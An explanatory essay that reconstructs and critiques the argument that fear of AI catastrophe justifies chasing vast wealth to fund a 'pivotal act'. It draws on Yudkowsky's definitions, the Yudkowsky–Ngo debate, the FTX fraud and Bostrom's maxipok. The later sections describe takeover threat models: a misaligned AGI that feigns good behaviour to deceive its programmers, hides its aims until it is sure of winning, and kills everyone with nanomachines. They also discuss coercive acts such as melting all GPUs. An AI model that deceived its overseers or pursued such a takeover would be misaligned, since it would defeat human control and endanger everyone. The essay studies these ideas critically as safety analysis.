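# Pivotal acts in AI safety, and whether they justify seeking vast wealth

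## The argument in outline and the ideas it uses

Some people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that advanced AI will destroy humanity unless somebody prevents it. One argument, built mostly from ideas in the AI-safety literature, concludes that a person who believes this should try to become enormously rich in order to prevent the catastrophe, even if the chance of getting rich is small. The argument depends on the idea of a pivotal act, which is roughly an action that decisively secures a good long-term outcome from AI or drastically raises the chance of one.

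### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The argument starts from the fear that companies will build AGI before anyone knows how to align it, and that people will then be unable to correct or stop a system more capable than they are.

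They fear an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The definition covers some outcomes in which humans do not go extinct. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to weigh such risks, includes the case of a misaligned superintelligence that takes control and creates a nearly worthless future, but preserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have preserved giant pandas. A worldwide totalitarian regime that never ends would also be an existential catastrophe. In this debate, "survival" is shorthand for avoiding all of these outcomes.

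Probabilities and odds are two ways to express the chance of survival. A 20% probability of survival is the same as odds of 1 to 4, meaning that catastrophe is four times as likely as survival. The choice between them affects how large an improvement appears. A gain of one percentage point roughly doubles the odds if the probability starts at 1%, but barely changes them if it starts at 50%. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, so each doubling of the odds counts as an equal step.

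An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a coastguard has one boat. It can send the boat to a dinghy and save 10 people for certain, or to a ship farther out, where the boat has a one-in-five chance of arriving in time to save 80. Measured in lives saved, the expected value of sending it to the dinghy is 10, and that of sending it to the ship is 0.2 × 80 = 16. Someone who ranks options by expected value alone would send the boat to the ship, despite the four-in-five chance of saving nobody. Economists call such a person risk-neutral.

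### The five steps

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humanity will survive the arrival of AGI only if someone performs a pivotal act, or is at least far likelier to survive if someone does.
2. A pivotal act needs vast capital, meaning tens of billions of dollars or more under one person's or group's control.
3. People should judge plans by their effect on the log odds of survival.
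4. By that measure, a small chance at vast capital beats a safe, modest contribution such as a research job or a steady donation.
5. No harm done along the way, and no moral rule broken, outweighs the gain.

The conclusion is that anyone with even a small chance at such a fortune should go after it aggressively.

No well-known text seems to state all five steps together, so this list is a reconstruction. The people who supplied its parts mostly did not mean them to fit together. Step 1 comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They wanted a term for actions that change the whole situation rather than just help a bit, and the term does not imply that whoever takes them is rich.

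The claim that a pivotal act needs vast capital has the least precedent in earlier writing. A looser idea, that one should first get very rich and then found or fund whatever will save the world, has circulated online for years, but it doesn't involve a pivotal act. The view that the world spends far too little on AI risk has more serious support. Modelling by the economist Charles Jones puts the right level of spending at no less than 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and above 20% of GDP in some scenarios (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). But this is an estimate of what should be spent overall on reducing the risk, and it doesn't follow that one person has to hold the money or that the money would buy a single decisive act. If anything, his figure makes a private fortune look small, since $20 billion would cover only a little over three weeks of spending at $310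 billion a year.

In a 2021 forum question, *What would you do if you had a lot of money/power/influence*, Greg Colbourn asked what a person with about $10 billion should do if they believed AGI was very near. One reply proposed hiring the best science managers available and offering safety help to the companies closest to a breakthrough. If those companies refused for reasons that seemed irresponsible, the person would go to the government. These may be sensible things to do with $10 billion, but none would be decisive by itself, and the last depends on persuading a government, which people who aren't billionaires can also attempt.

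The use of log odds also comes from Yudkowsky, who proposed in 2022, under the half-joking name of "dignity", that people measure their efforts by humanity's log odds of survival. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* calls the name depressing but keeps the measure, and offers "play to your outs", a phrase from card games, as a better frame for anyone trying to maximise the log odds of success. Both proposals had a largely psychological purpose, which was to help people who think the situation is nearly hopeless see that their work still counts. Turning log odds into a rule for choosing between financial gambles is a further, contestable step.

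The appetite for gambles in step 4 has a different source. Its best-known defender is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to work out where their money and effort will help others most. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen 2024) reprints an exchange in which the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a Benthamite, a utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried answered that he felt "very strongly" that the answer was yes. Risk neutrality about welfare differs from maximising log odds, though. Someone can accept either and reject the other, and the two can rank the same gamble differently. The reconstruction needs one man's measure and another's attitude to risk, and it is an open question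 whether they are compatible.

Almost nobody defends step 5 in print. At least one forum commenter has argued that people should adopt rule-breaking strategies for a gain in the odds of survival as small as one in a hundred thousand, but others in the thread disputed this. Yudkowsky rejects the step outright. The list includes it because without it the argument justifies only lawful and harmless ways of getting rich.

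### The nearest thing to a statement of the whole

The text that comes closest to making this argument is an attempt to explain someone else's reasoning. Days after FTX collapsed in November 2022, the analyst Samo Burja wrote about what the collapse meant for effective altruism, and the forum user peterhartree (2022) posted long excerpts in *Samo Burja*. Burja suggested that a genuine belief in the dangers of AGI "might well have been in part responsible" for Bankman-Fried's high-risk approach to wealth. On this account, the prospect of a near-term disaster, from AI or a pandemic, would have given him a reason to build up funds as fast as possible. Burja added that effective altruism, like most ideologies, makes it easy for the ends to justify the means, because if doing more good takes more money, questionable ways of getting it start to look like a lesser evil.

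Burja was guessing at a motive. His guess covers the urgency, the fortune, the gambling and the excuse, but he did not mention pivotal acts or log odds. Colbourn, who had asked about the $10 billion, replied under the post that he doubted the guess. He thought megalomania and pride were more likely causes, and he pointed out that taking customers' money went well beyond "high-risk" and was a crime. He also said that such reasoning would contradict everything Yudkowsky had written. Another commenter linked to Yudkowsky's warning against it from April 2022, seven months before the collapse.

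A narrower claim has better support. *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* argues that at least part of Bankman-Fried's taste for extreme risk came from how effective altruists reason about expected value. This can be true even if he never considered AGI when thinking about money. So the FTX affair is decent evidence that people act on something like step 4, but weak evidence that anyone has acted on the full argument.

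### Three ways of seeking capital

People can try to become enormously rich in morally very different ways, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating these as the same.

The mildest is lawful earning in order to give. Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* describes "earning to give" as taking a high-paying job to give away half or more of the income. Some people think AI makes this more urgent. *Could this be an unusually good time to Earn To Give?* is based on the idea that if AI makes white-collar workers redundant, people may have only a shrinking window to build up assets by working. But a salary does not add up to tens of billions of dollars, so ordinary earning to give is an example of the safe, modest contribution that step 4 ranks below the gamble. Somebody who accepted the argument and wanted to stay within the law would have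 to leave the well-paid job and start a company with a tiny chance of becoming gigantic.

A second route is to raise investment for an AI company. The founder then directs a great deal of money without owning most of it, and the investors expect a return. Under Colbourn's question, one commenter observed that having $1 billion is worth more as money than running a $1 billion company is worth as power, and Colbourn raised his figure to $10 billion in response. Founders and early employees can also grow rich on their shares. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could soon give a total of about $50 billion a year, a figure it calls fairly conservative. The problem peculiar to this route is that the company makes its money by building the technology its founders fear.

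The remaining way is reckless or unlawful acquisition, and FTX is the usual example. Bankman-Fried had promised to give away virtually all of his fortune to causes that included reducing existential risk. Within about a week of the crash, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience* that Bankman-Fried's estimated net worth had fallen from about $15 billion to below zero over two or three days. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison the following March, according to the biographical page *Contemporary Utilitarians*. At the sentencing, according to the report that Cowen quoted, Judge Kaplan described him as someone who would "flip a coin" over whether life on earth went on. The judge was plainly thinking of Bankman-Fried's views on risk, but he also made the simpler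 point that the customers' funds "were not his to use".

An objection to one of these routes may not apply to the others. Fraud is wrong, but that is no reason not to found a software company and give away the proceeds. The objection that a new AI laboratory speeds up a dangerous race does not apply to currency trading. Doubts about whether money can buy survival, however, apply to every route. Step 5 matters a great deal to a would-be fraudster, but an honest entrepreneur can drop it and keep most of the argument.

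### Maxipok

All five steps assume that survival is what counts. The usual justification is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule: when acting for the impartial good, maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. The reasoning is that if humanity survives, the future could contain an enormous number of good lives, so a small change in the probability of survival can outweigh almost anything else a person might do. Bostrom argued that for a risk-neutral utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He offered maxipok itself as a rule of thumb.

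Maxipok ranks plans by probability, while the argument above ranks them by log odds. When each plan's effect on survival is certain, the two rankings are the same, because log odds rise whenever probability does. The rankings can differ for gambles, so accepting maxipok does not commit a person to step 3.

There is also a serious case that maxipok is wrong. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the value of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with the subscript *b* for doing nothing useful and *x* for the action. Counting a catastrophic future as worth zero, the gain from the action is

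(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>) K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub> (K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>).

The left-hand term is the gain from making survival more likely, and the right-hand term is the gain from making the surviving world better. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the left-hand term.

The paper gives an example in which maxipok favours the worse option. In it, terrorists have a 1% chance of wiping out humanity this century with engineered weapons. A strong world government would cut that risk to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and a loss of cultural and moral diversity, permanently lowering the value of the future by 5%. If the free future is worth 100, the world government adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 by removing the risk and loses 5 by making the future worse, for a net loss of 4.

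Bostrom defends the rule by arguing that likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, so there is little to gain except by moving from the bad group to the good. The paper argues in response that a permanent dictator could produce a society anywhere on the scale from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum post that accompanied the paper, defended the rule on the grounds that most arrangements that permanently steer civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes. The commenter granted that this defence depends partly on the word "most".

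It matters for pivotal acts too, because a person or small group rich enough to decide how AGI arrives might also be able to decide permanently who holds power afterwards. If the commenter is right, a really bad settlement would already count as failure under maxipok, but one that made the future only 5% worse would not. Someone considering only the chance of survival would have no reason to avoid that 5% loss.

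## What counts as a pivotal act

To assess step 1 of the argument, we need to know which actions would count as pivotal, and many people use the term more loosely than Yudkowsky intended. He defined it in *Pivotal act*, an article on Arbital, a website where he was drafting background reading for alignment researchers. He wrote that pivotal acts are actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This excludes anything whose effects fade. Preventing a financial crisis would be good, but it would almost certainly make no difference a billion years later.

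In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), the forum user Raemon dates the article to 2015 and recalls that the term spread quickly after MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, released a series of conversations in 2021. He thinks most people picked it up from context and never read the definition.

Until late 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters. An AI taking over the universe would have been a pivotal event because it would have settled the outcome for the worse. Someone who asked for the easiest pivotal act might therefore have meant the easiest way to save the world or the easiest way to destroy it, and destroying it is probably much easier. In November 2021 a colleague revised the article, with Yudkowsky's agreement, so that "pivotal" now refers only to good events, the ones that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win".

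Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning he expects people to stretch it and asks them not to. Suppose a funder worried about extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher who wants a project she is sure she can finish proposes a paper on robotic cars and unemployment among truckers. If the funder asks what this has to do with extinction, she can answer that unemployment slows growth, slower growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Every link is possible, but the total effect is probably tiny. Yudkowsky describes this as a bait and switch, in which the danger of extinction attracts money that then pays for ordinary research.

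### Yudkowsky's own examples

In Yudkowsky's clearest example of a pivotal act, an AI can build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. Its operators use it to copy fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they get through a century of work in under four days. The world would not yet be safe, because the researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail. But without the device, they would be racing everyone else at equal speed, with little time to check their work. Yudkowsky thinks the extra time could by itself make the difference between a future with nearly all its possible value and one with almost none.

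The definition used before the 2021 revision fits this case better, because it included anything that changed the conditions under which people would later win or lose. Under the current definition, the uploads qualify only if they make success much more likely, which depends on how hard alignment is for people who have centuries to work on it.

The theorem-checking oracle is an AI confined so tightly that it can only prove theorems its makers chose in advance. A program checks each proof and then throws it away, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This could greatly advance mathematics, which is useful in alignment research. Yudkowsky still says the oracle isn't pivotal, because it would be one of a great many contributions to mathematical progress, whereas the fifty uploads would be the only uploads in existence. He adds that MIRI would make the oracle a research priority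 if somebody thought of a spectacularly clever use for it that put humanity on a direct path to winning.

Curing cancer isn't a pivotal act. Yudkowsky says it would be good for you but wouldn't resolve the alignment problem, and he says the same of proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. His list of non-pivotal acts also includes "making a billion dollars on the stock market".

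That entry matters to the case for getting rich because making a billion dollars, or even a hundred billion, doesn't in itself change what AI companies are building or what anyone knows about alignment. Money is therefore at most an input to a pivotal act. This doesn't refute step 2, since something may be necessary for a pivotal act without being one. But the person seeking the fortune has to name the act that the money would pay for and explain why it wouldn't happen otherwise. If the plan is to fund more alignment research, the money adds to what other donors and companies already contribute, and the guard applies to it much as it applies to the paper on truckers. The gift might still be good value, but it can't be justified by the importance of pivotal acts.

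### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky uses a deck of cards to explain how big a change has to be to count as pivotal. Humanity is dealing from a deck with some aces and many more low cards, and each card is a new AI system or some other development. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, and they can be good (red) or catastrophic (black). The dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. The analogy is his answer to people who say companies won't build general AI because consumers want voice assistants. A voice assistant is a low card, and drawing it leaves the aces in the deck.

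A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the dealing would continue. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable, but neither that nor slowing the deal by 1% would be pivotal. A joker that permanently kept any ace from turning up would matter enormously, though it wouldn't necessarily be good, since it would rule out the red aces too.

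These examples are very far apart, and Arbital has no rule for deciding whether a change in between, such as a move from 50% to 70%, is "drastic". Log odds, the measure in step 3, give the size of an improvement but no point at which it becomes pivotal. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 81, or about 6.3 doublings. Going from 50% to 51% multiplies them by about 1.04, or roughly 0.06 of a doubling. On this scale, the larger improvement equals about 110 of the smaller ones.

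Steps 1 and 3 therefore fit together less well than they seem to. A person who measures plans by log odds has no reason to prefer one enormous act to a hundred modest ones, provided the modest ones are available and together improve the odds as much. Someone who insists on a pivotal act must believe that the modest acts are unavailable or would achieve less, which is a claim about the world that doesn't follow from the definition.

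### Melting all the GPUs

The usual example of a pivotal act is melting or burning all the GPUs in the world. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI. Yudkowsky uses the example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, but says he doesn't advocate it. An AI that did this would have to operate safely in the open world, which would make it needlessly hard to align. He chose the example because it slightly overstates how powerful an act has to be, and because he can tell an outraged listener that he doesn't plan to do it.

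The disclaimer is less reassuring than it sounds, since he also says that every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable ideas. One reader asked whether anybody had ever felt better after hearing that the real proposal was a different but equally extreme one. Another replied that it did help, because an example nobody intends to carry out makes it clear that the discussion is theoretical. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* prefers a gentler example, using AGI to run thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers, which is close to Yudkowsky's fifty researchers.

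The GPU example is most useful as a test of alignment proposals. Yudkowsky asks whether a given proposal could align a system capable of shutting down all the GPUs in the world. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail because they only work for systems that are too weak to do this. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* still uses the example, calling it a classic, to argue that people might need months or years to understand an AI's plan well enough to trust it.

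### Stopping everyone else

People often use "pivotal act" more loosely, to mean anything that stops all rival projects from building a dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky himself uses it this way in *AGI Ruin*, for an act that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". The term has much the same meaning in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post about what happens if people learn to make AGI follow orders and that AGI then spreads.

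The two senses overlap, but an act can satisfy one and fail the other. The fifty uploaded researchers wouldn't stop any rival project. A group that destroyed every competing project and then ruled badly forever would stop its rivals but ruin the long-term future. Even a well-meaning group would still have to solve alignment after stopping the others, and it might go ahead with its own AI before it had. Much of this debate took place on the forum LessWrong, whose *Pivotal Acts* index lists a 2024 post by Thomas Cederborg. He warns in the title that shutting down all competing projects "might not buy a lot of time" because of internal time pressure.

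Raemon also objected to a looser use of the term, in which people call an act pivotal if it merely delays AGI for a few years or decades. A reply to his post argues that a delay can qualify if it comes with a way of turning the extra time into a good outcome. If a plan would succeed provided humanity lasted six years after the first AGI, then six years would be enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last as long as the problem takes to solve. Another participant had raised this point with people who described delay as pivotal, and it seemed to be new to them.

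How long is long enough also depends on when one expects AGI. In an earlier discussion, someone suggested that destroying the world's chip factories would be pivotal. The objection was that people would rebuild them within a generation and everyone would be back in the same position. The proposer replied that for someone who expects to die within two years, ten more years gives at least five times as long to work on alignment.

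People also make the opposite mistake of reading too much into the term. Johannes C. Mayer complains in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* (2023) that many people take it to mean using AGI to take over the world. The definition requires neither a takeover nor AI. Yudkowsky's list of potential pivotal acts includes enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced ones, which might not involve AI.

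The need for AI is a separate claim about what is feasible. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can do anything powerful enough today, because the people building AI would resist and are about as capable as anyone who might try to stop them. Whoever performs the act will therefore need an AGI. He also denies that there are any weak pivotal acts, which an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. If he is right about both, a billionaire who wants to perform a pivotal act needs an aligned AGI as well as a fortune, and he thinks nobody is on course to be able to build such an AGI.

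### A treaty, a law and a purchase

It isn't clear whether an international treaty would count as a pivotal act, which matters because Yudkowsky now argues for one. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that restraint by the most powerful actors only delays the danger unless both hardware and software progress stop completely worldwide. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) he called for something close to that. Governments would cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, lower the cap as training methods improved, and make multinational agreements to keep the work from moving elsewhere. According to a summary by Askwho Casts AI, which produces audio readings of such posts, he argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that only a global treaty on specialised AI hardware would be enough, and that closing any single company would not change the overall course.

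A treaty that every country obeyed would stop all rival projects, so it would count as a pivotal act in the looser sense. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher presents the case for such a treaty. He says that it must cover the whole world, because a superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it was built, and that researchers might need a lot of time to work out how to develop AI safely.

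The strict sense requires somebody to make good use of that time. A commenter on *New report*, which concerns a treaty proposal from MIRI, lists the objection that the treaty has no exit plan, but doesn't think this should decide the matter. Without an exit plan, the second component is missing again. Yudkowsky's nearest example is a unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies, and he classes it as borderline. A treaty is weaker than a world government, so signing one looks borderline at best. It would have a much better claim if it held until researchers had solved alignment. It would also take many people years of work, which makes it more like a pivotal process, a change of the same size that many people and institutions bring about together.

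A national law has a weaker claim to being a pivotal act. It binds projects in only one country, and Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A law that required safety tests before each release would slow AI development slightly. It might be well worth passing, and it might even lead other countries to negotiate a treaty, but then the treaty would be the candidate for a pivotal act.

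For somebody planning to become a billionaire, the most interesting case is buying a leading AI laboratory, because money might make that possible. If the buyer closes it, Yudkowsky estimates that the others would catch up within two years, and in 2022 one commenter put OpenAI's lead over the rest of the world at only about six months. If the buyer keeps it open and makes it far more careful, this helps if the laboratory would have reached AGI first, but it may no longer be first if the extra care slows it down. The purchase isn't a pivotal act in either case. It would contribute to one if the laboratory went on to build an aligned AGI and did something decisive with it, but the purchase alone doesn't bring anyone much closer to knowing how to do that.

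Plans that will probably fail are harder to classify. Commenters on *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* discussed a plan in which an AI nearly takes over, shows that it could have done far worse, and then shuts itself down to frighten governments away from AGI. One commenter agreed that the intended result would be pivotal but refused to call the plan a pivotal act. Frightened governments might well decide to build their own AGI before someone less careful did, and the commenter put the plan's chance of success at probably below 10%.

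Under that usage, an act has to be likely to work. But the definition also covers anything that drastically raises the probability of a win, and to someone who thinks survival is only 1% likely, a 10% chance of rescue is a drastic improvement. A pessimist could therefore count an action as pivotal that an optimist would consider reckless. A gamble for a fortune is less likely to qualify, because it has to succeed and the money then has to buy something decisive. If each step has a 10% chance, the plan has a 1% chance of working.

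### Whether the concept is useful

Some people would rather drop the term "pivotal act". A commenter on Raemon's post argued that it puts an artificial break into a continuous range of actions and encourages people to dream up heroic ones, even though most safety in complex systems comes from other kinds of work. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. The commenter admitted that a SWAT team in the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster.

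The same commenter worried that once people divide AI systems into strong ones that can perform pivotal acts and weak ones that can't, they will divide research tools the same way and dismiss any that work only on weak systems. The commenter also challenged readers to name a single pivotal act from the last three billion years.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects aligned AI systems to reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly. They could also take opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He thinks no single contribution has to be decisive, and that looking for a decisive one gives people an unrealistic idea of what AI laboratories should do.

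Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied to the commenter that you can't tell from general rules about complex systems whether AGI is an exception to them. He argued that because AGI is new in history, the absence of earlier pivotal acts is weak evidence. He also defended being specific, because people with vague plans never have to face the trade-offs, and he doubts that their optimism has much basis. Raemon made the related point that some plans sound helpful but don't get humanity out of the period of acute danger, and that many of them wouldn't do so even in combination. He said people who dislike the term "pivotal act" should stop using it rather than water it down.

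Much of this disagreement is about AI rather than the term. If AI improves gradually and many projects stay close together, small measures have time to accumulate and the power plant is a fair comparison. If one project can pull far ahead within months, there may be very few chances to change the outcome. The commenter who wanted to drop the term accepted that it is worth asking what safe outcome any plan is supposed to lead to. Asking this achieves most of what guarding the term is meant to achieve, and it doesn't require a threshold between pivotal acts and other acts.

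The guard has also irritated people. One reader gave up on Arbital after a few paragraphs, suspecting that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage it reports were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Another thought "pivotal act" sounded like a literature professor's phrase and that people were bound to exaggerate with it, so they suggested the duller "gigayear benefit" instead.

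Yudkowsky accepts that these qualitative judgements would be unnecessary if people could reliably estimate how much each action improves the long-term outcome, but he doesn't expect that they can. Step 4 depends on such estimates, because it claims that a small chance at vast capital does more for survival than a research job. If the estimates are too weak to support that comparison, calling the goal a pivotal act doesn't make the gamble any easier to justify. The idea also adds little when the estimates are strong enough.

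## Whether survival requires a pivotal act

The fullest case for step 1 comes from a text conversation on Discord in September 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, moderated. *AGI Ruin* put much of the same case into a numbered list the following year. In both texts, Yudkowsky mostly answers the doubts he expects from the other person rather than building an orderly proof, and he asked readers not to treat any one of his replies to Ngo as his main argument.

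His premises are roughly these. Several developers will become able to build AGI within a short time of one another. One misaligned AGI is enough to destroy the world, and the first developer's caution won't make the others careful. So the first developer has to use its AGI to stop the others while it still can. It should give the AGI one limited task, because an AGI with a limited task is easier to align than one with free rein. But the task must be one that a harmless AI couldn't do, because no task that modest would stop the other developers.

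Ngo complained that talking about pivotal acts "builds in doom by default", since it assumes the world will end unless somebody intervenes. He and Yudkowsky agreed to set this aside, and Ngo then argued within Yudkowsky's terms. The complaint is fair unless the premises about rival developers are true, because those premises imply doom by default.

### How long the first developer has

Yudkowsky told Ngo that at best, with many other social difficulties already gone, a very few developers would have AGI to themselves for three months to two years. *AGI Ruin* argues that others would catch up because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, which will let weaker and weaker groups build an AGI with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power.

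Guesses at when the next developer would destroy the world range from six months to three years after the leader could have done so. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, but it does require this gap to be shorter than the time it would take to make the other developers safe by ordinary means.

Someone who expects slower AI progress might doubt that survival requires a pivotal act. In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI would cross sudden thresholds, as humans seem to have done when they acquired culture. Ngo thought there would be few, because people fill in whatever AI can't yet do. If an AI can do nine tenths of a job and a person does the rest, not much changes on the day the AI learns the last tenth. Yudkowsky replied that complicated histories usually contain some thresholds, and that AI's future looks smooth only because nobody knows it yet. He expected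 companies to build profitable businesses by combining people with one thing that AI does well, but he thought they would keep the money and attempt nothing more ambitious.

Steady improvement could plausibly produce a jump. In comments that Ngo and Yudkowsky published in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that lower error rates could improve long chains of reasoning much more than proportionally. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90%. The AI would go from useless to reliable at such tasks even though its error rate fell gradually. People can make the jump smaller by catching mistakes along the way, as Ngo argued, but only if they can still follow the work.

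Gradual progress also doesn't obviously give the leader more time. Without a sudden leap, rivals probably stay close together, and the leader's head start could be shorter than Yudkowsky fears. But gradual progress does give people practice. Christiano objects that Yudkowsky's emphasis on the "first critical try" plays down how much people can learn from failures that aren't critical.

*AGI Ruin* accepts that developers will learn a lot from weaker systems but denies that this will be enough, because some problems appear only in dangerous ones. The example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. If that problem appears about as early as the average alignment problem, around half of all alignment problems will first appear after AIs can already hide them. Yudkowsky is open that the average is a guess, but the general worry doesn't depend on the exact fraction.

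The premise has held up so far on the number of companies, since more than one is working at the frontier in 2026. The size of the gap between them is harder to judge, because the distance between today's leading models is a good guide only if AGI comes from improving the same methods. Yudkowsky told Ngo he doubted that it would. He expected the dangerous system to be one that gets more capable when its owner runs it for longer on more chips, which GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, didn't do. If AGI depends on a new idea, a company that looks a few months behind could suddenly be a year ahead. But Yudkowsky also admitted that AI had gone further without such ideas than he had expected, so his doubt is a weak reason to ignore the current rankings.

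### Whether one misaligned AGI is enough

*AGI Ruin* starts from two claims. The first is that an AI can be very intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make it kind. The second is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who might interfere. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would therefore have a reason to get rid of humans, even if it had nothing against them.

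In Yudkowsky's usual example, an AGI with internet access orders proteins from commercial laboratories and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them, producing nanomachines that spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. The speed and secrecy matter at least as much as the nanomachines. Such an AI would hide its real aims until it was nearly certain of winning, so people wouldn't get a series of small attacks to learn from.

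Christiano thinks that aligned AI systems, which by then would be numerous and widely used, could make such an attack much harder. If he is right, other AIs would already be looking for security holes, watching for suspicious activity and doing much of the research that a misaligned AGI would need to do in secret. They might outmatch it even if it were cleverer than any person.

The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked this question in the title of his October 2022 post, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* It's a better question than whether good AIs would outnumber bad ones, because defenders can have far more resources and still lose. They have to notice the dangerous system before it acts, and they need both the means and the permission to stop it. In Yudkowsky's example, defenders have to watch every company that makes proteins, while the attacker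 only has to find one that nobody is watching. Human defenders have struggled to detect much bigger targets. The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history after agreeing to ban such weapons, and Shulman points out that the United States couldn't be sure it was happening.

A made-up example shows how much survival could depend on defence. Suppose five more developers reach AGI, as Yudkowsky expects to happen within two years of the first, and each has an independent 20% chance of building a misaligned one. If every misaligned AGI is fatal, the chance of survival is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. Now suppose that defenders would stop nine out of ten misaligned AGIs. Each developer then brings a 2% risk of catastrophe, and the chance of survival rises to 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 90%. This improvement could come without a pivotal act, from a thousand people who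 each make attacks slightly harder.

But developers will keep arriving. If each brings a 2% risk, the chance of survival falls to about 60% after 25 of them and 13% after 100. Defences therefore have to keep improving. If the risk from each newcomer halved with every further group of five, the chance of surviving all of them would never fall below about 82%. So the disagreement is partly about whether defences can improve fast enough as AGI spreads. Yudkowsky expects defenders to fall behind very quickly, and Christiano thinks they could stay ahead.

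The 20% also matters because the argument assumes that at least some later developers will get alignment wrong even if the first gets it right. If the leader found a cheap method and published it, the others would have strong reason to use it, since none of them wants to die. They would then tend to succeed or fail together, unlike the five independent developers in the example.

Figures like these show that the premise depends as much on the strength of the defences as on how dangerous one AGI would be, though they can't settle who is right.

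### Whether restraint can spread

*AGI Ruin* argues that even if the leading developer stopped, Facebook AI Research, whose leaders it describes as openly scornful of AI safety, could still destroy the world six months later. Building an AI as harmless as a sponge wouldn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. If the large developers all held back, they would only delay the danger.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about voluntary restraint, but Ngo hoped that governments would restrain everyone else. He expected governments and the wider public to put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID, and thought it possible, though unlikely, that they would match the effort on climate change. He reasoned that people understand a problem better as it gets closer, and that examples of misaligned AI would accumulate. Yudkowsky replied that a ban would take an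 effort more like a world war, because governments would have to threaten allies that were making a lot of money from AI.

Shulman agreed that AI would be much harder to ban than chemical weapons, which had little military value. But he pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, which runs through ASML, a Dutch company whose machines each contain more than 100,000 parts. Yudkowsky asked how long the world would need to rebuild that chain if it disappeared. Shulman guessed more than two years and less than ten. Yudkowsky found that reasonable and changed his mind somewhat about a ban on AI chips, saying it might need only as much cooperation as the First World War, rather than the Second.

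That weakens the premise, since ten years is much longer than the three months to two years he gives the first developer. But controlling the supply chain only limits new chips. People would still own the old ones, and better algorithms would keep making them more useful. It's also unclear whether governments would agree to use that control.

### An AI that does only one thing

Yudkowsky and Ngo agree that a limited AI is easier to align, but disagree about how much it can do before the limits stop working. When Ngo proposed using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can, Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He would rather have it design nanotechnology, which he considers less dangerous, though still lethally so.

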